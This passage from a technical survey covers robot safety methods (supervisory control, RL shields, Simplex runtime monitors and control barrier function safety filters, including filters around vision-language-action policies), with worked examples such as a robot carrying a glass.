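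Most mathematically possible deviations could never happen physically. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, June 2026) uses language models to select the plausible ones. The model receives the automata, the safety rule and a description of the system in ordinary language, and proposes extra transitions that could represent real faults. A conventional program then checks every combination of the proposed transitions.

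One study compared GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a small manufacturing cell, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and a protocol for sending messages over unreliable channels. People judged which of the proposed transitions were physically feasible.

| Transitions | Manufacturing | Therac-25 | Message protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematically possible | 108 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Proposed by GPT-5.2 | 18 | 9 | 16 |
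| of these, feasible | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Proposed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 21 | 168 |
| of these, feasible | 14 | 8 | 60 |
| Feasible and proposed by both | 13 | 5 | 5 |

With GPT-5.2's shorter lists of transitions, the program finished in all three cases. It found that the manufacturing cell's supervisor withstands 15 of the 18 proposed transitions together, but not, for example, a failed unloading. When unloading fails, the supervisor treats the part as gone from the buffer and lets the next one in, so the buffer overflows. For the Therac-25, the program found that the machine is unsafe if a nurse can select electron mode and then choose a mode again, which Shih and colleagues identify with the flaw behind the real accidents. With Claude's longer lists, the program ran out of time after 24 hours in two of the three cases, because each additional transition doubles the number of combinations.

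The shorter lists were faster to check but incomplete. Claude found one feasible transition that GPT-5.2 had missed in the manufacturing cell, three in the Therac-25 and 55 in the message protocol. The program's results are exact for the transitions on its list, but the guarantee doesn't cover faults that the language model doesn't propose. Newer models may miss fewer faults, but nobody can confirm from the list alone that it is complete.

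If the supervisor cannot keep the robot safe under a plausible fault, an engineer can add the fault to the plant as an uncontrollable event and compute a new supervisor. Safety then holds however often the fault occurs, as it does for the other listed failures. If no supervisor exists for the extended plant, the robot needs another skill or sensor.

### A supervisor from recorded runs

Sometimes there is no plant to extend, only a record of what the robot has done. The method by Liu and colleagues, published in March 2026, needs three finite sets of data:

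- runs that somebody has observed;
- the observed runs that ended with the task complete;
- runs that are known to be impossible, which we can call N.

Let K be the set of completed runs in the record that also meet the requirement. A nonblocking supervisor that permits exactly K in every plant consistent with the data exists if and only if K is nonempty and, for every history s in K̄ and every uncontrollable event u,

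su ∈ K̄ or su ∈ N.

This is the controllability condition with N in place of the unknown plant, so only N can rule out an uncontrollable event.

Liu and colleagues apply the condition to a robot that a disturbance can push. In one data set, the record contains two successful routes and a dead end, and N contains seven impossible runs. The condition holds, so a supervisor exists. This supervisor blocks the dead end, which a version of the method that ignores task completion would permit. Another data set also contains two successful routes, but the condition fails. The record shows the disturbance pushing the robot from one of these routes into danger, and the data do not establish whether a push can occur after the first move.

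More observations do not always help, because each additional run in K adds histories for which the designer has to rule out unwanted events. If the data are insufficient, Liu and colleagues compute the largest part of the requirement that the data can support.

No finite record can satisfy the condition if the glass robot may retry forever. Any grasp may miss, so the record must contain a run that continues from the miss to a delivery. That run includes another grasp, which may also miss and so requires another run. If the robot calls a person after three failed grasps, 15 complete runs are enough, seven ending in a delivery and eight ending with the person's help. N must also rule out every other uncontrollable event at each point in these runs, including a drop during a firm carry.

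## Shielding compared with supervisory control

Recording runs is risky when a reinforcement learner chooses the actions, because it learns by trying things out. A robot that explores freely will sooner or later carry a loosely held glass. Researchers in formal methods responded with the shield, a program placed between a learner and its environment to block unsafe actions. Bloem and colleagues had coined the term for software in general, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning. For a pure safety rule, a shield can block the same actions as Ramadge and Wonham's method. The two approaches differ in what they guarantee about finishing a task and in what they can do once a skill is running.

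### Computing a shield

The designer supplies two automata. The first, the abstraction, coarsely describes everything the environment may do in response to the robot's actions. The second, the safety automaton, follows the run and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule.

In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a learner controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the safety automaton has to track how long ago it last moved.

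A program combines the two automata into a game between the environment and the robot. In each round the environment chooses an observation o, the robot answers with an action a, and the game moves from its state g to δ(g, o, a). The robot wins if the game never reaches an error state. Let Win₀ contain all the other states. The program repeatedly keeps only those states in which the robot has an answer to every observation:

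Winₖ₊₁ = {g ∈ Winₖ : for every o, some a has δ(g, o, a) ∈ Winₖ}.

When the set stops shrinking, it is the winning region, Win. In state g, after observation o, the shield permits every action a for which δ(g, o, a) is in Win.

The game for the water tank has 602 states. Its shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it stops the inflow for three seconds. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, and neither does starting to carry a loosely held glass. In both cases, the computation finds the last point at which refusing the action can still prevent a later violation.

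Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far could break the rule after that action, whatever the learner did next. This property corresponds to maximal permissiveness in supervisory control and likewise does not account for probabilities. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won, so the real tank may overflow without contradicting the theorem.

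### Before or after the learner

A shield placed before the learner sends it a list of safe actions at every step, and the learner picks one. A shield placed after the learner checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works even with a finished policy that was trained without a shield, so it is the natural choice for a network that somebody else has trained.

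When a shield replaces an action during training, the designer has to decide whether to penalize the learner for its original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the reward, the learner has no reason to avoid unsafe choices, since the shield always corrects them. A penalty discourages unsafe choices but does not guarantee that they disappear from the final policy. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

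The learner can also rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In an early experiment, a simulated robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9 × 9 grid in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The program computed the shield in two seconds. Robots without a shield broke the rules during training, while the shielded robot did not and also learned faster. An unshielded robot trained with heavy penalties never reached the highest reward. On a second grid with a moving opponent, only a shielded robot that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. The abstractions were exact in both grids, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

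Shielding does not prevent a learning algorithm from converging. The environment and the shield together form another environment of the same mathematical kind, so an algorithm that converges in every such environment also converges here, to the best policy the shield permits. The argument requires that the shield choose replacement actions in a fixed way and that, except in simple cases, the learner observe the shield's state as well as the environment's.

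### The glass as a game

The glass plant becomes a game if the environment chooses how a running skill ends and the robot chooses what to do when no skill is running. The game requires a move in every round, so the robot also needs a "wait" action that starts no skill.

Win₀ contains every state except X. The first round removes CL, because the environment can answer with "dropped". L stays, because the robot can put the glass back or wait. The second round removes nothing, so the winning region consists of T, G, H, L, CH, B and D. Like the supervisor, the shield forbids "start carry" in L and permits it in H.

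This agreement holds for any plant in which the robot can always wait and the environment can act before the robot's choice takes effect. If an uncontrollable event leads from a state to a losing state, that event can occur whatever the robot does, so the first state is also losing. If no such event exists, the robot can stay safe by waiting. A state is therefore losing exactly when the backward search from the forbidden states adds it to W. The winning region contains all the other states, and the shield blocks exactly the controllable events that lead out of it.

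The equality covers only the safety part of the supervisor's computation. In the doorway example, when the robot could not yet stop during a carry, the full algorithm found no safe nonblocking supervisor. The same plant does have a shield, which lets the robot grasp the glass, put it back when the grip is loose, and wait, but never carry it. This shield is correct by the theory's definition.

### Waiting, replacing and timing

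| | Supervisor for skills | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The plant can produce any permitted event next | The environment and the robot take turns |
| Promise | Safety and a remaining route to a finished task | Safety and at least one permitted action |
| Response to an unsafe choice | Refuses it | Leaves it off the list or replaces it |
| Usual time of decision | Before each skill | At every time step |

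A shield must always leave the learner an action, so solving the game can reveal some dead ends. Suppose again that the robot has no "put back" skill, and that the designer also leaves out "wait". The robot then has no safe move in L, so L is losing, which makes G and T losing too. If the designer adds "wait", all three states return to the winning region, and the robot may stand at the table forever with a loosely held glass. The shield then permits the kind of safe dead end that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

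A deadline such as "deliver within 60 steps" is a safety rule, because a run that breaks it does so after finitely many steps. A designer might add one to restore progress, but no shield can enforce it because every grasp may miss, whereas a nonblocking supervisor exists.

A shield's ability to replace actions is an advantage in the doorway. If the robot makes ten decisions per second and can brake, a shield has 100 opportunities during a ten-second carry to substitute braking for the policy's next movement. A supervisor that decides once per skill needs a forcible event to brake during the carry. But the shield needs a model of what each small movement can lead to, and nobody has one for a neural grasp. The designer can also run a shield once per skill, using the nine-state model, but it then has no more influence over a running skill than a supervisor would.

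Replacing an unsafe action can also leave the robot stuck. In Alshiekh and colleagues' basic construction, the shield substitutes an arbitrary safe action. If the robot is holding the glass loosely and the planner requests "start carry", the shield may substitute "wait". The state does not change, so a planner with a fixed policy will request the carry again. Substituting "start put back" would solve the problem, but the safety rule does not rank it above "wait". A refusal at least returns the decision to the planner, which may have information about the robot's goal.

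### When one theory can solve the other's problem

Shield synthesis is a simple case of reactive synthesis, which computes a program that reads an input and writes an output in every cycle so that the whole run satisfies a formula. Alonzo Church posed the reactive synthesis problem in 1957, decades before supervisory control theory. Engineers would like to use either field's tools on both kinds of problem, but the nonblocking condition makes it difficult to translate one kind into the other.

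The usual formulas of reactive synthesis are evaluated on each run separately, but nonblocking depends on which other runs were possible. For example, a run in which the robot misses the glass forever can occur in a nonblocking system, where a firm grip was possible each time, or in a system where no grasp can ever succeed. The run alone isn't enough to tell which system produced it.

Ehlers and colleagues therefore use a formula about branching futures, which requires that a marked state can be reached from every reachable state. They also require the solution to be maximally permissive, whereas reactive synthesis normally accepts any solution. With these two additions, they reduce the basic supervisory control problem to reactive synthesis. The reduction applies to finite task runs, a single supervisor and full observation, so it covers the original glass plant but not the version in which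 the camera reports only "closed". *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt, 2020) computes the maximally permissive supervisor, also for finite runs, with a fixed point of the kind used to solve games.

Robots that work indefinitely need a theory of infinite runs. *On the Relation between Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar, 2017) compares the two fields in this setting. Let A be the set of infinite runs the plant can produce and G the set the designer accepts. Reactive synthesis treats A as an assumption and looks for a controller that ensures every run is either outside A or inside G. Supervisory control also requires that every history the supervised plant can reach has a continuation in A.

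This extra requirement rules out controllers that meet their specification by making their own assumption false, as the grocery robot's did. Schmuck and colleagues use this by translating a reactive synthesis problem into a supervisory control problem, with inputs as uncontrollable events and outputs as controllable ones. If the translated problem has a solution, a program can narrow the outputs the supervisor permits to one at a time. The resulting controller solves the original problem and never makes the assumption false. However, some solvable reactive synthesis problems have no supervisor, because they can only be solved by making the assumption false.

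In the other direction, the controller outputs a set of permitted events in each cycle, and the plant responds with one of them. When A is topologically closed, one problem has a solution if and only if the other does. Topologically closed means that an infinite run belongs to A whenever all its finite beginnings are possible. The plain glass plant, with a waiting event added so that its runs can continue forever, meets this condition.

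The fairness assumption about grasping violates the condition that the simple translation requires. Every finite beginning of an endless series of misses is possible, but fairness rules out the series as a whole. The simple translation therefore stops working when the designer adds the assumption needed to guarantee delivery. Schmuck and colleagues also give a weaker condition for some plants in which inputs and outputs alternate. This condition is closely related to assumptions that no controller can falsify.

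For the general case, Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, translate supervisory control into ordinary reactive synthesis indirectly, by way of an obliging game. In such a game, a player has to win and also leave the opponent a way to achieve its own goal. A 1995 solution required complex manipulations of automata, while theirs works on sets of states with existing tools.

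These methods do not always return a most permissive supervisor, and for infinite runs there often is none, as the example of unlimited waiting at the table showed. In *Compositional Supervisory Control via Reactive Synthesis and Automated Planning*, Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues give up maximal permissiveness so that they can use planning and synthesis tools to find a single adequate solution. Their translations keep the components separate, which avoids a potential exponential growth in the size of the problem. A single adequate solution suits a robot that needs only one good way to do its job. It is less suitable for a robot with a separate planner, because the supervisor may refuse safe skills that the planner selects.

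### Supervisors inside a learning algorithm

Two papers bring supervisory control directly into reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) treats some actions as uncontrollable, such as a machine breaking down. A standard learning model would account for breakdowns through the probabilities of the next state. That is enough for maximizing average reward, but a rule about sequences of actions can only be checked if the breakdown appears in the sequence.

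The motivating example has two robots and a buffer that holds one item. The first robot must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up, and it may deliver only to an empty buffer. If it picks up an item while the buffer is full, and the second robot breaks down before emptying the buffer, the first robot cannot meet its deadline. The rules are therefore not controllable, and a designer can discover this before training. The supremal controllable sublanguage repairs them by letting the first robot pick up an item only when the buffer is empty.

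Raman and colleagues then modify Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. The learner chooses only among actions that don't break the rules, and it keeps a separate set of estimates for every combination of states of the automata that track the rules and rewards. They tested the modified algorithm on a simulated robot that had to collect three items in order and return without making a U-turn. The robot could accidentally drop the first item while carrying all three. If it did, it had to put down the other two and pick up all three again in order. After 500,000 training episodes, the robot completed the task about 95% of the time while still exploring. With exploration switched off, it completed the task every time by the best route.

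Raman and colleagues use a supervisor that does not enforce nonblocking. They use marked states for violations instead of finished tasks, and note that handling both meanings would require changes to the method. Their algorithm therefore resembles a shield placed before the learner, with an added controllability check on the rules.

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, asks when a learner restricted by a supervisor can still find the policy that would be best without one. To find that policy, Q-learning needs to keep trying every action in every state. A supervisor that always blocks some action in some state prevents this, but one that blocks the action only after certain histories may not.

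Let K be the set of permitted action sequences and all their prefixes. K covers the environment if, for every non-goal state s and every action a, some sequence in K leads to s and remains in K when a is added to the end. Chen proves that the supervisor preserves the original optimum if and only if K covers the environment. Chen assumes that the environment is known and deterministic, and that the supervisor can block any action.

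Chen illustrates the condition on a 4 × 4 grid, where the learner starts in the top left corner:

- If the rule forbids two moves to the right in a row, K covers the grid. A learner that enters the second cell of the top row from the left may not continue to the right. But it can reach the same cell by going down, right and up, and then the move is allowed.
- If the rule allows a move to the right only immediately after a move down, K does not cover the grid. No downward move ends in the top row, so the learner can never try moving right there.

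Most safety rules resemble the second case. The glass supervisor never permits "start carry" in L, so it does not cover the plant, and the learner never finds out whether loose carries would increase its reward. This is the intended result for a safety rule. With a supervisor that preserves the optimum, the learner may end up with a policy that breaks the rule. In the first case, if the goal lies straight to the right, the learner can discover that going straight is best even though the supervisor forbids it. Chen's condition is more useful for temporary restrictions during training, such as those a teacher places on a student, than for rules that must always hold.

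### Samples, probabilities and several robots

Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee needs an abstraction that includes everything the environment can do. Computing such an abstraction exactly can be impossible for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden changes. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) divide the state space into cells and estimate the transitions between them by simulation. They simulate every action from a set of systematically chosen points in each cell and record the cells where the runs end. They then solve the safety game as usual.

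One of their examples is a bouncing ball that loses some speed at each bounce. Every tenth of a second, a controller decides whether to hit the ball, but hitting it works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. The penalty is 1 point for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball come to rest. A controller trained with these penalties needed only about 48 hits in two minutes, but it was still not safe, because the larger penalty made failure rare without ruling it out.

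Sampling lets engineers build a shield from any simulator, however complicated its equations, but they lose the proof of safety. Unlike the boxes that Reissig and colleagues draw around each motion, samples may miss cells that the system can reach, and the shield can then permit a fatal action. If 1% of the starting points in a cell lead to danger, 16 randomly placed samples would all miss them 85% of the time. Brorholt and colleagues therefore claim statistical safety, which they found achievable with a moderate number of samples.

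They also found that shields used during training gave better results than shields added afterwards. A policy trained without a shield may rely on actions that the shield later replaces. Most current robot policies were trained without one, so adding a shield will probably reduce performance somewhat unless the designer retrains the policy with the shield in place.

Other shields limit risk instead of excluding it. Brorholt and colleagues credit Jansen and colleagues with introducing shields for probabilistic systems. Such a shield can compute, for each action, the lowest probability of harm the robot can still achieve after taking it, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose a firm carry drops the glass 0.1% of the time and a loose one 5% of the time. With a threshold of 1%, the shield permits firm carries and blocks loose ones.

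Such a shield depends on accurate probabilities, and its threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk still builds up over a run. The designer could instead limit the risk of the whole run to 1%, but then there may be no single most permissive shield. For example, if two optional manoeuvres each carry a 0.8% risk, a shield can allow either one but not both.

The game grows as quickly with the number of robots as a plant model does with the number of components. Designers can avoid solving a joint game by giving each robot its own shield, which can rely on guarantees that the other shields enforce. Suppose two robots travel along a corridor, one behind the other. The front robot's shield prevents it from reversing. The rear robot's shield assumes this and only has to keep enough distance to stop. If the guarantees do not depend on each other in a circle, the separate proofs combine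 into one for the whole group. The separate shields may be stricter than a joint shield, because the front robot cannot reverse even when the other is far behind.

When some states are hidden, a shield can keep a list of possible states, as a supervisor does, and it faces the same limits. Brorholt and colleagues cite work by Carr and colleagues on shielding in environments that the learner only partly observes.

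### Learned safety for robot policies

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, September 2026) uses an idea close to the winning region to train vision-language-action models. It fine-tunes the policy with a safety critic, a second network that estimates whether the robot can still avoid harm from its current state. Training rewards progress on the task where the critic estimates that the robot can avoid harm, and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. Earlier methods typically subtracted a penalty for harm from the reward, which can leave the policy either unsafe or too cautious.

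The critic needs examples of safe and unsafe situations, but nobody has labelled every step of a robot's camera footage, so Tayal and Nambi used a vision-language model to score the images against a written rubric. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, their method lowered the cumulative safety cost by an average of 57% compared with the earlier method SafeVLA, and raised the success rate by 0.13.

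In ShieldVLA, a network learns the boundary between safe and unsafe states from another network's scores. Despite the name, this is not a shield in the sense of Alshiekh and colleagues, where a synthesis program derives the boundary from a model and a rule. The training needs no symbolic model, so it can cover situations that no designer has listed. But the trained policies still do harm, since 43% of the cost remains, and no theorem limits how often they do. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a separate safety layer to the policy. This layer works on the geometry of the robot's motion rather than on a symbolic game.

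## Runtime assurance and safety filters on robots

The safety layer in VLSA works while a skill is running, when a supervisor that only permits or refuses skill starts cannot intervene. Engineers call this runtime assurance. In a Simplex architecture, a monitor switches from the learned policy to a trusted controller when danger is near. A safety filter keeps the learned policy running but alters its commands. Both designs depend on knowing which states still allow the robot to avoid harm.

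### Switching to a trusted controller

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with three components: an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches control of the machine between them. Engineers originally used the design to test new controllers on systems where a fault would be dangerous. The unverified controller can be a neural network because the safety argument does not depend on its decisions.

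The argument depends on the recoverable set R, which contains every state from which the safe controller avoids all unsafe states and brings the machine to a known safe condition. Suppose the machine is in R when the monitor makes a check. The monitor predicts every state the machine could pass through before the next check if it follows the learned controller's proposed command. It permits the command if all of these states are safe and the machine is certain to be in R at the next check. Otherwise the safe controller takes over, and it can recover because the current state is still in R. By induction, the machine stays safe for the whole run if it starts in R.

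This assumes that the safe controller takes effect immediately. Let τ be the time between checks and D the delay before a switch takes effect. If the monitor leaves the learned controller in control now, it can next switch after τ, and the safe controller takes effect D later. The prediction therefore has to cover τ + D, assuming the worst commands the learned controller could give in that time.

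For example, suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. If it brakes immediately, it needs 0.5 metres to stop. But suppose the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, and the policy can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared until they do. In those 0.3 seconds, the robot can travel up to 0.345 metres and reach up to 1.3 metres per second. It then needs up to another 0.845 metres to stop, so the monitor may leave the policy in control only if the wall is more than 1.19 metres away.

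Nesti and colleagues applied the design to a pole balanced on a motor-driven rotating arm. The state x contains two angles and two angular speeds, and they approximated R by the ellipsoid of states with xᵀPx < 1, with the matrix P found by optimization. The monitor switches to the safe controller when xᵀPx reaches 1 and switches back when it falls below 0.1, a gap that prevents rapid switching. They note that the monitor should check a predicted state, since one bad command could carry the pole beyond recovery. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. They never lost control of the pole in their tests, but the safety proof is incomplete without the prediction.

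### How far ahead the monitor must look

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much the prediction matters. Their wheeled delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. For most tests, they replaced the learned controller with a conventional path-following one and reversed its turning commands to simulate a fault. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking one 50-millisecond step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs.

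It was not enough on the physical robot, which has wheel slip and motor delays that the equations omit. The table combines the results for three arrangements of safe controllers on paths of three curvatures.

| Look-ahead | Largest distance from the path | Interventions | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
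| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

A 0.75-second lookahead worked in every test, but Jäger and colleagues found that figure by trial and error, so the proof does not cover it. They propose including slip, motor delay and acceleration limits in the design-time analysis instead.

Their system also has more than one fallback. One safe controller drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while another drives at 1.5 metres per second and can return to the path sooner. The monitor leaves the unverified controller in charge as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the monitor may switch to a faster fallback once that fallback can recover from the current state. The set of states from which a fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so a program computes a separate set in advance for each range of curvature. At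 run time, the monitor only requires the state to lie in the sets for the bends ahead.

In simulation, the robot with both fallbacks strayed an average of 0.44 metres before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when it had only one. The unverified controller therefore had slightly more freedom with both. On the hardware, all three violations with the half-second look-ahead happened with the two-fallback version. Jäger and colleagues traced violations of this kind to switches straight to the faster fallback. A set computed from idealized equations evidently allowed some of these switches too early.

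In the final experiment, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot along an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run. The monitor's calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

### What a robot holding a glass can fall back on

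For many wheeled robots, the fallback is to slow down and stop. Nesti and colleagues built a second system around a rover that can drive through a corridor at 3 metres per second. As a laser scanner detects obstacles getting closer, the safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 and then to 1 metre per second. If an obstacle comes closer still, the controller stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network may drive again. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command followed within one 100-millisecond control period. The balanced pole, however, would fall if its motor stopped, so its safe controller has to keep balancing it.

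A robot carrying a glass is between the two. With a firm grip, it can stop and keep its fingers closed, but it may have to brake gently. Suppose the water spills if the robot decelerates at more than 0.5 metres per second squared. The robot in the earlier example then needs 1.69 metres to stop from 1.3 metres per second, and the clearance the monitor must enforce grows from 1.19 to about 2.04 metres. An emergency stop that cuts the power is a bad fallback if the gripper needs power to hold the glass.

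If the grip is loose, standing still does not help because the glass keeps slipping. The robot would have to set the glass down, so a state is recoverable only if a free surface is within reach and the grip will hold long enough to get the glass there. In the middle of a room, there may be no recoverable state, and the monitor would then have no valid moment to switch, however good its sensors were.

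A better fallback can enlarge the recoverable set only up to a limit. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, by Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), describes this limit using the backward reachable set, the states from which the system will fail whatever the controller does. Computing this set exactly requires known equations of motion and a low-dimensional state. The usual alternative is to choose one fallback and accept its smaller recoverable set.

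### Returning control without going in circles

A monitor that hands control back to the learned policy can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. The policy takes the robot away from its goal, the fallback brings it part of the way back, and the cycle repeats. The supervisor that Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested on a 6,000 kg robot has a rule to prevent this cycle. Its monitor detects a bad action only from the resulting state, after the robot has already lost progress.

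Let V be a non-negative number that measures how much of the task remains. Suppose a rejected action can raise V by at most Δ. The rule lets the learned policy resume only after the fallback has reduced V by at least δ from its value when the recovery began, with δ greater than Δ. Accepted actions also reduce V. From the start of one recovery to the start of the next, V therefore falls by at least δ − Δ. Since V cannot fall below 0, the number of recoveries is at most

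1 + V_max/(δ − Δ).

With V_max = 100, Δ = 2 and δ = 5, there can be at most 34. Heydari Shahna and colleagues also prove that every learned phase and every recovery ends, so the robot reaches its goal in finite time. This is the third promise, that the task will finish. The proof requires many conditions, including exact state measurements, a bound Δ that holds for every possible disturbance, and a fallback that works from every state in which it may have to take over.

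In the 24 trials on the physical robot, the monitor triggered eight recoveries, and all eight returned control to the learned policy. In simulation, the robot reached its goal in all 20 episodes with the rule and in 18 of 20 without it. The other two episodes ended because the supervisor found no permitted way to continue. The simulation is weak evidence that the rule was needed, since the learned policy alone and the fallback alone also succeeded in all 20 episodes.

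### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter corrects the policy's command instead of replacing the policy. Most filters of this kind use a control barrier function, a function h of the physical state that is at least 0 in every state the designer accepts and negative in all others. The filter permits a command u in state x only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command and α is a positive constant. The inequality lets the robot use up its safety margin, but more slowly as the margin shrinks. If it holds all the time, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a robot that starts with a positive margin always keeps one. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's command:

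minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x).

For many robots ḣ depends linearly on u. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in about a millisecond.

Suppose a hand moves in a straight line towards a wall, and the designer wants it to stay at least 5 cm from the wall. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres and v its speed towards the wall. Then h = d − 0.05 and ḣ = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.05). With α = 2 per second and a policy that always commands 0.4 metres per second, the filter does the following.

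| Distance from wall | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 45 cm | 0.8 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 25 cm | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 15 cm | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0 | 0 |

A moving obstacle adds a term to the condition. If the wall were a person's arm approaching at 0.3 metres per second, the condition would be v ≤ 2(d − 0.05) − 0.3. At 15 cm the limit is −0.1 metres per second, so the filter makes the hand back away.

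The designer still has to choose h and α so that the robot can always satisfy the filter's constraint. Once the filter limits the hand's speed, the hand has to decelerate at αv, which is 0.8 metres per second squared at first. If its motors can manage only 0.5, the hand will overshoot. Reducing α to 1.25 prevents this, and the filter then begins to slow the hand at 37 cm instead of 25. The recoverable set in a Simplex design accounts for the same braking limit.

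Jäger and colleagues prefer switching to a fallback controller over filtering the policy's actions. They argue that a filter may turn its correction on and off rapidly near the boundary, which wears out the motors, and that its optimization may have no solution when several constraints conflict. But a filter lets the policy keep acting while correcting it, which matters for a grasp or a handover, where the fallback controller cannot complete the task.

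### Filters around vision-language-action models

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter of this kind around π0.5. It uses data from cameras and laser scanners to mark each cell of a three-dimensional grid as occupied or free. A program then solves Poisson's equation on the free space, with the solution fixed at 0 on every obstacle surface. The solution is smooth and positive throughout the free space, so it can serve as h without a separate formula for each obstacle.

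The filter has to protect the whole arm. Wilkinson and colleagues cover the arm's surface with sample points a known distance apart and enlarge the obstacles by that distance, so if every point is safe, the surface between them is too. Each point adds one inequality on the joint speeds. When the gripper closes on an object, the software adds points on a box around the object. A uniform grid of 1 cm cells would take 262 milliseconds per update, so the team uses 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task, which reduces the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

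They tested the filter in 1,600 episodes per system on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that adds obstacles to tabletop tasks. Their comparison includes VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the end of the arm.

| System | Avoided collision | Completed task | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without points on the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
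| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as VLSA but did not complete more tasks safely. Most of the reduction in collisions came from protecting the held object. On a real Franka FR3 arm, the filter ran 150 times per second, and the arm moved two objects without a collision while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. These runs show that the system is fast enough for real use, but they are too few to estimate a collision rate.

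*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes the scene more simply. A vision-language model names the one object the arm must not disturb, and software fits an ellipsoid around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and the filter keeps all five away from the object. If the object moves, the software follows it by tracking points in the camera image.

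Across six patterns of hazard motion, collisions fell from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%, and tasks completed without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. These percentages are not directly comparable with Wilkinson's because Agarwal counts any displacement of the hazard by more than 1 mm as a collision, even if the arm never touched it. The share of episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered episodes and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones.

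### Detecting danger and choosing a way out

Geometric checks cover collisions, but much of what can go wrong when a robot handles a glass doesn't depend on distance. Tabbara and colleagues mention spilling a liquid, toppling something indirectly and placing a heavy item on a fragile surface. They trained one network to estimate whether an action will violate a restriction written in ordinary language. If the network predicts a violation, the filter searches for a similar action that the network rates as safe. The filter reduced violations and partly generalized to restrictions absent from training.

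A safety filter must notice that the robot is in danger and pick an action that avoids the harm. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) found that learned models were much better at detecting danger than at choosing a safe action. The test used the simulator itself as a perfect predictor. At each decision, the policy proposed 16 short movements, each starting from different random noise. If the simulator predicted that the policy's first choice would break a rule, for instance by pushing another object or tilting a carried one too far, the filter executed the proposal with the fewest predicted violations. On two benchmarks of tabletop tasks, this raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points.

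Bolla then trained networks to predict the violations. Their score is the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen unsafe case as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best networks scored 0.864 across all situations, but only 0.551 to 0.560 when ranking the 16 proposed movements within a single situation. A network that was not given the proposed movement also scored 0.864 across situations, so the gap arose because the networks had learned to recognize dangerous situations but had learned hardly anything about which movements were dangerous.

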